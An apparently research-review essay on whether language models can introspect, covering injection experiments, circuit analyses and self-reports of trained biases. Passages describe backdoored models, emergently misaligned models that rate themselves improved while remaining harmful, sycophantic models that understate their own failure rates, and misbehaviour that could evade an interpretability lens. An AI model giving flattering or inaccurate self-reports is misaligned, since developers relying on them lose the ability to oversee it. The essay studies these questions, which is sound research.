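Changing a model's activations and seeing its self-report change doesn't by itself show that the model monitors its beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected the vector for a false answer, such as Rome as the capital of France, and the model then rated its own belief in that answer higher. They took this as evidence of self-monitoring. But if the model bases its rating on the names in the question, disturbing its representation of "Rome" would change the rating even if the model wasn't monitoring its belief.

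A report of a pull could mislead us in the same way. Suppose researchers measured a hedging bias in a model's activations and found that the model reported a stronger pull whenever the bias was stronger. The correlation would be real, but the topic might explain both, because models hedge more about consciousness than about arithmetic and could guess this from the question alone. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of the task could require privileged access.

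### What would count as introspection?

Researchers disagree about whether a model would be introspecting if it reported an unusual internal state because it had detected one. They disagree partly because philosophers have never agreed on what introspection is in people.

On one family of views, a mind knows its own states by representing them. D. M. Armstrong and William Lycan compare this to perception, with an inner sense that scans the mind's states. David Rosenthal holds that the representation is a higher-order thought, meaning a thought about another mental state. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose a dedicated monitoring mechanism. On any of these views, a model needs a separate internal state about a pull towards hedging in order to introspect that pull.

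Peter Carruthers thinks we know our own minds by interpreting ourselves, with the same abilities we use to interpret other people. By that standard, a model that rereads its hedged replies and concludes that it is biased has learned about itself the way people do. Comșa and Shanahan had this sort of theory in mind when they accepted Gemini's guess about its temperature.

Alex Byrne defends a "transparent" procedure, in which I find out whether I believe it will rain by thinking about the weather rather than examining my beliefs. This might work for finding out what one is inclined to say. A model asked whether it would hedge on a question could consider the question and see what answer it reaches. But the procedure seems a poor way to discover a bias. If something makes "perhaps" seem like the right answer, a model that considers only the question will reach that answer with no sign that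 anything influenced it.

Singh and colleagues criticize the first family. They think that phrases like "introspective awareness" suggest a dedicated capacity to inspect internal states, even when researchers define the phrase by what the model can do. They therefore require second-order representations, and they illustrate what this rules out with an example from the philosopher William Ramsey. The bent metal strip in a thermostat changes reliably with temperature, but saying that it represents the temperature explains nothing more unless the system uses it as a stand-in for the temperature. Likewise, the threshold rule they imagine, which reports altered activations, might be only a link in a causal chain.

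They suggest three kinds of evidence that would make an internal feature look more like a representation of the model's own processing:

- It responds to other kinds of abnormal processing, if "my processing is abnormal" is what it is supposed to represent.
- The model uses it for other purposes, such as lowering its confidence or checking its work.
- It follows the intervention itself and not some side effect, such as unusually large activations, when researchers produce one without the other.

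*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains why behaviour alone rarely settles this question. An animal trained to call out when it sees red might be responding to the red apple in front of it or to its own experience of red, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The essay also suggests that not every influence of an inner state on speech should count as introspection. Our beliefs can affect our choice of words without our intending it, which seems different from deliberately examining a belief.

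Others set a lower bar for introspection. Anthropic's summary of Lindsey's work states that a model is capable of introspection if it can correctly identify its own private internal states, though it refers readers to the full paper for the complications. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* responds to the objection that models may only be noticing an irregularity. It argues that detecting the change is introspective access if the report meets Lindsey's conditions of grounding and internality and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. On this view, an anomaly detector could be the first stage of introspection rather than an alternative to it.

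The study's task meets several of these conditions. The text stays the same, and the researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no steered writing of its own to read. The evidence on whether the answer is more than a direct translation is indirect and concerns the model's attention heads.

Much of this dispute is about a word. Both sides can agree that a disturbance inside the network caused a correct report, and still disagree about whether to call that introspection. None of the views affects the cause claim, which is true of any output. None of them can establish the content claim either, because whether a model is biased towards hedging is a question about how it behaves. They differ over what the access claim requires and how much it matters:

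| View | What the report must rest on | What follows for the access claim |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sense, higher-order thought, Singh and colleagues | A state that represents the bias | Accurate reports can't establish it without evidence about how the model works inside |
| Inference (Carruthers) | The model's interpretation of itself | It can be false even though the model has self-knowledge |
| Transparency (Byrne) | The subject the model is asked about | It is probably false, since the model never examines the bias |
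| *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* | An internal change, not translated directly into words | It can be true if the model detects the bias as a change |

Even the most generous of these views supports only part of a typical report of a pull. If Qwen detects an injection and says "apple", it has arguably registered that something happened, but not a thought about apples. Similarly, a model could have access to the fact that its processing is odd but be guessing when it reports "a pull towards hedging". The claim that a model has access to the particular bias it describes needs evidence that its description would also have changed if the bias had been different.

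A bias from training raises a further difficulty on either view. Researchers switch a push on for one trial and leave it off for the next, so the push makes the model's state unusual. A hedging bias that training built into the weights is present in every conversation, so it is part of the model's normal state and a detector of irregularities would have nothing to respond to. Lederman and Mahowald note that their results concern only injections, and that models may know about their own preferences through other mechanisms. If models have no such mechanisms, they should be worse at noticing a permanent bias than any other kind of push, however often they report one.

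## What happens inside the network when a model reports a push?

If a model has a detector of irregularities, researchers should be able to find it in the network and stop the reports by turning it off. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemma-3-27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They injected vectors for 500 concepts at layer 37 of the model's 62 layers and asked it Lindsey's question about injected thoughts. Gemma detected 38 per cent of the pushes on average, but the rate varied widely by concept, from all 100 trials for "garlic" to none for "silk".

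Gemma gave no false positives in these experiments, where the prompts numbered the trials from 1 to 10. But some higher numbers led to false positives. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples. So a number in the prompt can be enough to make a model consistently report a push when there was none.

### How a push removes the default "no"

To see what happens between the push and the answer, Macar and colleagues used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates one feedforward step and splits its output into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an activation a, which measures how strongly it is present, and a direction w, which it adds to the residual stream. The researchers scored each feature by how far it favours "Yes" over "No":

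score = a × w · (u_Yes − u_No)

Here u_Yes and u_No are the vectors that turn the final residual-stream vector into logits for "Yes" and "No". The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores, which most strongly favour "No", as candidates for what they call gates.

The leading gate, in layer 45, is most active when nobody has injected anything. Its activation falls as the push gets stronger, whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it, so a graph of activation against strength looks like an upside-down V.

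The researchers can change a feature's activation from F to T by adding (T − F)w to the output of the feedforward step, where w is the vector the feature adds per unit of activation. When they left the push in place but returned the gates to their levels without a push, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they instead gave the gates their lowered levels on prompts with no push, Gemma wrongly claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1 per cent of trials.

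Making the same change to the 200 features that most favour "Yes" had almost no effect. Gemma therefore seems to answer "Yes" mainly because something has weakened its default "No".

Macar and colleagues searched the layers just after the injection for features that become more active as a push grows and whose output lowers the activation of a gate. They found hundreds of thousands, which they call evidence carriers. Some match the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others normally respond to interjections or changes of subject in informal writing.

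When the researchers returned all the carriers to their normal levels, the leading gate's activation roughly doubled. But returning only the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection just slightly, so no small group of carriers seems to be necessary for detection, and the evidence for this half of the circuit is weaker.

### Could a single direction towards "yes" explain detection?

A simpler explanation may be that some concept vectors happen to point along a direction that makes Gemma say yes, and those are the ones it appears to detect. Macar and colleagues tested this using the direction d from the average undetected concept vector to the average detected one. They split each vector into its component along d and the remainder, then swapped one of these parts with the matching part of a concept vector from the opposite group.

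| Concepts | Detection with original vector | Component along d swapped | Everything else swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

The two swaps had similar effects. If only d mattered, the first swap would have turned each group into the other and the second would have done nothing.

Their other test checks whether detection depends only on how far the injected vector v points along a fixed direction w. If the model said yes whenever w · v was above some positive threshold, v and −v could not both trigger a "yes", because w · (−v) = −(w · v). The researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's and tested both the result and its negative. Both triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of well-detected concepts, compared with 3.2 per cent of pairs of poorly detected ones.

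This is good evidence against a single direction, but weaker evidence against the account in *Introspection or entropy?*, in which steering makes a model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have said. That account roughly predicts that a default "no" will weaken whichever way you push, and many of the gates are also active in ordinary text around negative answers to questions. A natural test is to ask the model whether 1 + 1 = 3 and see if a push lowers the same gates.

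The direction d may also matter for reports about hedging. Macar and colleagues measured where ordinary text falls along it. Scientific abstracts and legal documents were towards the end associated with detection, while self-correction, questions about the model's own identity and explicitly hedged passages were towards the other end. If this carries over to pushes, Gemma would be unlikely to report a push towards hedging. But this could be peculiar to Gemma, which never detected "irony" or "karma", whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns.

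### Naming the push

To test naming separately from detection, the researchers started Gemma's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, so Gemma only had to say what the thought was about. Detection worked best when they injected the vector in the middle layers, while naming kept improving as they moved the injection to later layers. This difference isn't very strong evidence of separate mechanisms, because a "bread" vector injected close to the output can directly make the word "bread" more likely.

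The gates provide better evidence. Returning them to their normal levels removed about three quarters of Gemma's detections but only a fifth of its correct names (from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent). A model can therefore deny a push while still having the information needed to name it. This helps explain why Lederman and Mahowald's models detected so many pushes that they couldn't name.

The two abilities overlap a little. Gemma gave the right name in 46.9 per cent of its detections for concepts it rarely detected, and in 66.1 per cent for concepts it detected at least 90 per cent of the time.

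### Where the default "no" comes from

The pretrained version of Gemma has at most a faint trace of this circuit. It claimed to detect a thought in 42.3 per cent of control trials and in about 40 per cent of trials with a push, so a "yes" from it is not evidence of a push. The leading gate's upside-down V is also much weaker in this version.

To find out when the ability appears in training, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published snapshots from each stage. After the stage that trains the model to imitate good replies, it reported a push 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of replies and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. After DPO, the model reported a push 9.8 points more often when there was one than when there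 wasn't.

Macar and colleagues repeated the training with pairs of replies from a single subject, such as mathematics, code or text in several languages, and each subject produced some ability to tell pushes from controls. When they shuffled which reply counted as better, the ability disappeared. Nobody had taught OLMo to detect injections, so the ability looks like a side effect of learning to prefer one reply to another. The researchers don't know how the training produces it.

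Post-training can also hide detection. Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research found that much of this behaviour depends on one direction r in activation space. To find r, researchers subtract the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. They can then remove it from the residual stream:

h′ = h − w(h · r / ‖r‖²)r

The weight w sets how much of the component along r is removed at each layer. With a push of half the usual strength, this removal raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Four other models also improved, some by much less, and removing a random direction of the same size usually didn't help.

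The removal changed how much we learn from Gemma's answers. Before it, a "no" had a likelihood ratio of about 0.89 and would lower the probability of a push only from 0.20 to 0.18. Afterwards, the ratio was 0.39, and a "no" would lower the probability from 0.20 to 0.09. The false positives made a "yes" weaker evidence of a push, but it was still nearly nine times as likely with a push as without one.

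Detection could have risen this much without any improvement in the detector itself. Suppose that removing r added about 2.7 to the logit of "yes" relative to "no" on every trial, with or without a push. That would raise detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, which could easily be mistaken for zero, to 7.3 per cent. On this reading, Gemma's network had already been registering many of the pushes, and a trained reluctance kept the answer at "no". The leading gate also kept its upside-down V after the removal, so the refusal direction and the gate seem to be different things.

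Another experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports this reading. The researchers trained five models on about 1,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply affirmed having thoughts or internal states and the other denied it. Detection rose in most of the models and false positives stayed near zero. The version that worked in all five was fairly modest, with preferred replies that claimed only that something in the model plays the same role as a feeling. Training the models to sound emotional sharply increased false positives, and training them to hedge made no difference. (The researchers also trained a vector specifically to improve detection, which raised it further still.)

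Training that never mentioned pushes may still lead a model to deny that anything is pushing it. A model that wrongly denies a push could still be right to deny that it is sentient, because registering an injected vector requires no subjective experience.

### How models find the disturbed word

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids the yes-or-no question by asking models which of ten words, if any, researchers have disturbed. The text stays the same, and only the first token of the answer counts. The researchers labelled the words with digits, letters or number words, in order or shuffled, to check that the models hadn't just learned to associate a label with a place in the list. The table gives averages over all six versions. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time.

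| Model | Names the right word after a push | Names any word after a push | Answers "none" without a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 62% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 76% | 88% |

Qwen and Gemma are about six times as likely to name any word with a push as without one, but Llama is only twice as likely. Llama is also very sensitive to the format. With shuffled digits, it claimed a disturbance in 26 of 30 prompts that had none.

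The researchers added the vectors at or near the first layer, so the models might have noticed an odd word rather than an odd activation. To check, they left the activations alone and replaced one of the ten words in the text with the name of the concept. The models picked out the replaced word in at most about 11 per cent of trials. This makes an odd word alone an unlikely explanation, but the prompt asked about injected vectors, so a model that noticed a strange word could sensibly have answered "none".

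To find which parts of the network produce the answer, the researchers examined attention heads. Each attention step has several heads, which independently fetch information from earlier positions. An automated search found 32 heads in the middle layers of each model (3 to 4 per cent of its heads) that together strongly affected whether it reported a disturbance. The study calls these gate heads. When the researchers kept the push but replaced the gate heads' outputs with what they would have been without it, "none" answers rose from 38 to 82 per cent in Qwen, from 25 to 61 in Llama and from 24 to 81 in Gemma.

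One or two heads in a later layer, which the study calls router heads, have more influence over which word the model names. After a push, they attend more to the token just after the disturbed word. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the token after a different word, all three models named that word most often.

The most informative experiment combines outputs of the two groups of heads from different runs. The researchers might take the gate heads' outputs from a run with the third word disturbed and the router heads' outputs from a run with the seventh word disturbed, then insert both into a run with no disturbance. When the model names a word, it usually names the seventh.

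| Model | Names the word from the router heads' run | Names the word from the gate heads' run | Names any one other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.1% | 4.9% | 2.0% |

In the opposite case, the router heads carried the location of a push but the gate heads had their normal outputs. The models still answered "none" in most trials (76, 54 and 74 per cent). As in the larger Gemma model, information about a push can be present in the network without reaching the answer. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that models don't translate the disturbance directly into a report, though it doesn't settle whether models represent their own states in the sense that Singh and colleagues require.

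Macar and colleagues found no individual attention head that mattered much, probably because their task differed from the ten-word task. In their experiments, the push was apparently still active at the position where Gemma began its answer, so feedforward steps at that position could respond to it directly. In the ten-word task, the push affects an earlier position, and only attention can bring information about it to the answer.

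The study also suggests why random vectors of the same size produce no more reports than no injection. An attention head responds to a change in a key only as far as its query aligns with that change. For concepts that the models located well, the main change in the keys was only 1.1 to 1.2 times as large as for concepts they located badly, but the queries aligned with it 1.2 to 1.8 times as strongly. This is a correlation, and the researchers haven't altered the alignment directly. If alignment is the cause, a strong bias could go unreported because it lies in a direction that the gate heads barely respond to.

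### What can a model put into words?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ask the broader question of which internal representations Anthropic's Claude models can talk about at all.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the residual-stream vector at position t would change the final vector at that position and every later position t′. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

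J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and converting the result into logits gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to a single context. The averaged matrix also gives each vocabulary token its own direction at each layer, and the researchers call the set of sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the J-space makes up under 10 per cent of the activity inside Claude and can hold only a few dozen concepts at once.

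In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it. When the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" before it answered, it said "rugby". To test whether the J-space is special, they then split ordinary concept vectors, of the kind Lindsey uses, into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside the J-space had 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance. Swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest at the same strength.

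Some of this follows from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The small effect of the remaining 93 per cent of the vector is more surprising, because that part also carries information about the concept.

Reports of injected thoughts show the same pattern. The part of the injection inside the J-space made Claude name the concept nearly as often as the pure lens direction did, while the rest rarely did so even at several times the strength. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that copy J-space contents from one position to later ones. Turning these heads off reduced how often Claude reported the injected concept from 54 to 9 per cent, while turning off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it.

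A concept can be in the J-space without having been injected. In one test, the researchers injected nothing but wrote into Claude's answer a claim that it had detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which was already prominent in the J-space while Claude was reading the question. A report of an elephant would then have a real internal source, and only the claim that somebody had put it there would be false.

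Biases outside the J-space are a bigger problem for self-reports. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. A strong tendency to write Spanish was affecting its words, but its report about the language didn't depend on that tendency.

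A tendency to hedge could work in the same way. If frequent hedging in the training data and many rounds of character training have made the tendency automatic, it may affect what Claude writes without passing through the representations that Claude can describe. Claude's account of the pull could then depend on whatever ideas about its character were in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues raise a similar possibility about misbehaviour, which they think the lens might not detect if a model has practised it enough.

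Asking the right question can sometimes bring hidden information into the J-space. Claude can break lines of text at the correct width with no numbers appearing in the lens. When asked how long a line is, it usually answers correctly, and numbers then appear in the lens. However, the line is in the text for Claude to count, whereas a hedging bias may leave no such record. The lens in its basic form also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so a model could be able to report a bias that the lens misses because it has no one-word name.

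The researchers also removed the strongest J-space contents while Claude described its stream of consciousness. It still wrote fluently, but its descriptions became mechanical and detached, as they did when it described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support descriptions of experience in general, so vivid wording in a report of a pull isn't a sign that the model has examined itself.

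### Would a natural bias use the same circuits?

All of these experiments on injected thoughts use disturbances that wouldn't arise in normal use. In the ten-word task, the added vector was three to six times as large as the activation it was added to. The detailed work on circuits comes from open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The J-space findings come from larger models, but Anthropic is studying its own models, and outsiders can apply the method only to open ones.

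Transcoders only approximate the network's real computation, which is one reason *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* analyzes attention heads instead. That study tested only one layer and one strength of push per model. Its researchers suggest testing next whether the gate heads contribute to unprompted reports. Macar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their mechanism plays a part in other kinds of introspection.

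This mechanism may not respond to a trained bias, because such a bias is part of the model's normal state. Gemma's gates are most active in that state, so probably only a bias that comes and goes would change their activity.

The reactions that Gurnee and colleagues observed in Claude look more promising. When they put words into Claude's reply that went against its preferences, "BUT" appeared in the J-space. When Claude failed to suppress a thought they had told it not to have, "damn" appeared. These reactions come from training rather than from an injected vector, and they occur when the model's output conflicts with what it would otherwise do or has been told to do. That is fairly close to what people usually mean by a pull. Showing that a model's reports of being pulled depend on reactions like these would take a further experiment.

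## Do models report biases that they acquired in training?

Models can correctly describe some biases they acquired in training, even if a detector of unusual activations would miss those biases. To show this, researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a new tendency without describing it in words, then ask the model about itself in a new conversation. These experiments are closer to the case of a model reporting a pull towards hedging than concept injection is, because nobody adds anything to the activations while the model answers.

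### Describing a tendency learned from examples

Betley and colleagues introduced this approach in their 2025 paper *Tell me about yourself*. They trained one model on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one, and another on programs with security flaws. When they asked about these tendencies with no examples in the prompt, the first model described itself as risk-seeking, and the second could write "The code I write is insecure". In a third experiment, they trained models to play Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it or revealing the aim.

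In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments with open models. The table gives the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

| Tendency | Fine-tuning every layer | Fine-tuning one layer | One steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices (Gemma-2-9B) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code (Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B) | 82% | 85% | 87% |
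| Make Me Say, "ring" (Gemma-2-27B) | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Make Me Say, "spring" (Gemma-2-27B) | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The last two columns connect trained biases to pushes. In the one-layer version, training changes a single weight matrix W to W + αbaᵀ, where a and b are vectors that the training sets. For an input x, the output becomes

(W + αbaᵀ)x = Wx + α(a · x)b

The training can therefore move the output only along the direction b, and a · x determines how far. If a · x hardly varies between inputs, the fine-tuned model is the original model with a fixed steering vector added on every input. Bozoukov and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without changing the weights, and these worked about as well.

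A trained bias can therefore be nearly equivalent to a steering vector that is always applied. Based on a similar earlier result, Macar and colleagues suggest in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that knowledge of such tendencies may share mechanisms with the detection of injected concepts. Alternatively, the vector may produce the answer directly. One test required a one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a vector that makes a model choose gambles could easily make it choose the word "risk" too.

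The word game is harder to explain this way. A player who says the secret word loses, so training shouldn't simply have made "ring" more likely, though it may have favoured related subjects such as weddings. The models also weren't just describing themselves as generally reckless. Vectors for risky choices led Qwen to call its code insecure in only about 20 per cent of answers, and vectors for insecure code led it to call itself risk-seeking in about 10 per cent.

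Betley and colleagues also trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The models could sometimes correctly report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't name the trigger. As with injected concepts, it seems easier for a model to report that something is there than to identify it.

### When the bias and the report come apart

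Morris and Plunkett's worry about causal bypassing applies to all of these results, because training may have produced the tendency and the description separately. One way to check for this is to train the tendency away and see whether the description changes too.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Either kind of training can make a model more harmful, even on unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on corrected versions of the same material.

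At each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts for harmfulness. They also asked the models to assess themselves, for example as good or evil. In one version of the test, a model had to answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which trait applied to it. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-assessed harmfulness was 0.79. The table gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

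| Stage | Harm, trivia | Self-rating, trivia | Harm, code | Self-rating, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The harmful training raised the self-ratings almost as much as it raised the harm. But after the corrective training, the trivia models' self-ratings fell 83 per cent of the way back to their original level, while the harm fell only 44 per cent of the way. In the code models, self-ratings and harm fell by similar proportions.

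Vaugrante and colleagues scored only the most harmful of ten replies to each prompt, so a model that had become mostly harmless could still get a high harm score. This may explain part of the gap. Even so, the two smaller trivia models remained fairly harmful while rating themselves as much improved. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something useful about a model's safety by asking it. That seems right for a newly harmful model, but asking could falsely reassure developers about a model that training has only partly repaired.

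### Reporting random preferences

"Risky" and "harmful" are rough labels, and a model has a decent chance of guessing them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for something more exact. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character cared about five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each one. The character always chose the option with the higher score:

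score = Σᵢ ωᵢoᵢ

Here ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and oᵢ is the option's value for that attribute, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40, and ignore the other three attributes. A flat with values of 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height scores 72 − 32 = 40. A darker flat with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 4 = 44, so Macbeth chooses it. The training data included 50 such choices for each character but not the weights.

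The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't had the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01.

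This design rules out two of the easier explanations. The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. They also couldn't have relied on common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The reports are still far from precise, as a correlation of 0.54 means they account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

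When Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best figure the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. Those correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could account for some of that accuracy, because these preferences weren't random.

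Plunkett and colleagues allow that fine-tuning the models to use the weights may also have given them a disposition to report the weights, and they don't claim that the models introspect. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest that the reports may be "stored self-knowledge". If so, GPT-4o can report that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings in much the same way as it reports that he killed Duncan, without examining how it chooses flats.

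### Predicting its own answers

A model might also learn about its tendencies by working out what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the second character of the answer would be an "a" or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning. Before training, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

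The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and it predicted its behaviour on new tasks correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. Similarly, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama predicting GPT-4o.

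A further experiment bears on whether the model relies on a stored description of itself. The researchers changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent. If it had relied on a fixed description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often. This is fairly good evidence that a prediction can depend on the tendency it describes, perhaps because the model works out its answer internally before reporting a property of it.

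The advantage disappeared on the task that most resembles reporting a pull. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would change an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5 per cent. Models also did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of their replies or the sentiment of a film review they would write. This makes sense if models predict their behaviour by simulating it, because a network can't simulate a whole review before producing the next token.

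Later researchers have disagreed about what models' advantage in predicting themselves shows, since every model is also most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports tests in which models' judgments about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that the advantage exists but attributes it to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned. He doesn't think it shows that a model is aware of its own processing.

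### Is the model describing itself or AI assistants in general?

A model that claims to have a pull towards hedging is describing its behaviour across many conversations, not just in one answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested claims about such general behaviour on nine evaluations and twelve models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. The models included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In the sycophancy evaluation, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back, then asked the model to estimate those rates.

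They scored each kind of prediction by its correlation with the measured rates. These are the averages across models and evaluations:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
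| The model, asked about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

On these tests, several other models' reports of their own behaviour are a slightly better guide to Claude's behaviour than Claude's own reports. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model the record of its own past behaviour, it did worse than a separate model that read the same record. Frontier models' self-reports weren't detectably better than those of smaller models, though the uncertainty is wide enough that they could be modestly better.

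The models' poor self-reports were also consistent. Their estimates changed little when the researchers repeated the questions, and on two of the evaluations the models almost always denied bad behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B's estimate of how often it would abandon a correct answer was 0 per cent on every subject.

The one reliable effect of asking models about "you" was to make their answers more flattering. Where a high rate would be harmful, models estimated their own rates about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Reluctance to confess may not fully explain why direct questions failed to reveal some biases. The researchers also ran a list experiment, in which a model says how many statements on a list are true without saying which ones, and it revealed nothing where direct questions had failed.

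A model that knew it gave in to users too often, but couldn't say in which subjects it did so most, would score zero on these correlations. Reports of a pull usually concern the overall level, so a low correlation doesn't show that they are wrong. But the understated rates suggest that models often get the level wrong too. There was also a small sign of knowledge specific to each model. Estimates based on the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with the variation that other models' behaviour couldn't predict. For sycophancy the correlation was 0.21, though that analysis wasn't planned in advance.

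*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) separates self-reports from behaviour more strictly, because a question about values can influence how a model behaves later in the same session and so make the two agree. When the researchers used separate sessions and controlled for each model's general style of answering, the relationship between self-reports and behaviour held at scale on only two tasks, and only because of a few models. One task concerned honesty. The other tested implicit associations, and on it models that more strongly endorsed unbiased judgment made more stereotyped associations. The researchers attribute this to a common origin in training. A model's self-report can therefore be reliably related to its bias and still suggest the opposite of how it behaves.

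### Rating a passing state

Some states that models claim to notice, such as growing boredom with a task, would vary during a conversation. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested whether a model's numerical ratings of its own states could track such changes. They generated 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday matters with Llama 3.2 3B as the assistant. After each turn, they asked it to rate its happiness, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They compared each rating with a probe score, which measures how far the model's activations point along a direction that separates, for example, happy replies from sad ones.

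The numbers that the model wrote were nearly useless, because it kept giving the same one or two ratings. The researchers therefore used the probabilities it assigned to all ten digits:

expected rating = Σᵢ i × P(i), for i from 0 to 9

If the probabilities of "7" and "8" shift from 80 and 20 per cent to 60 and 40, the expected rating rises from 7.2 to 7.4, although the most likely answer is still 7. The rank correlations between these expected ratings and the probe scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across the four states. When the researchers steered the model along a probe's direction, its rating changed as predicted. They concluded that the ratings depended causally on the states.

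Later in the year, Martorell and Bianchi revised the paper and largely reversed its conclusion. Steering still changed the ratings, but asking the question disturbed the state that the model was rating. The ratings mostly tracked the probe scores measured after the question and barely tracked the model's state before it. That earlier state is the one we care about when a model reports that something was pulling at it.

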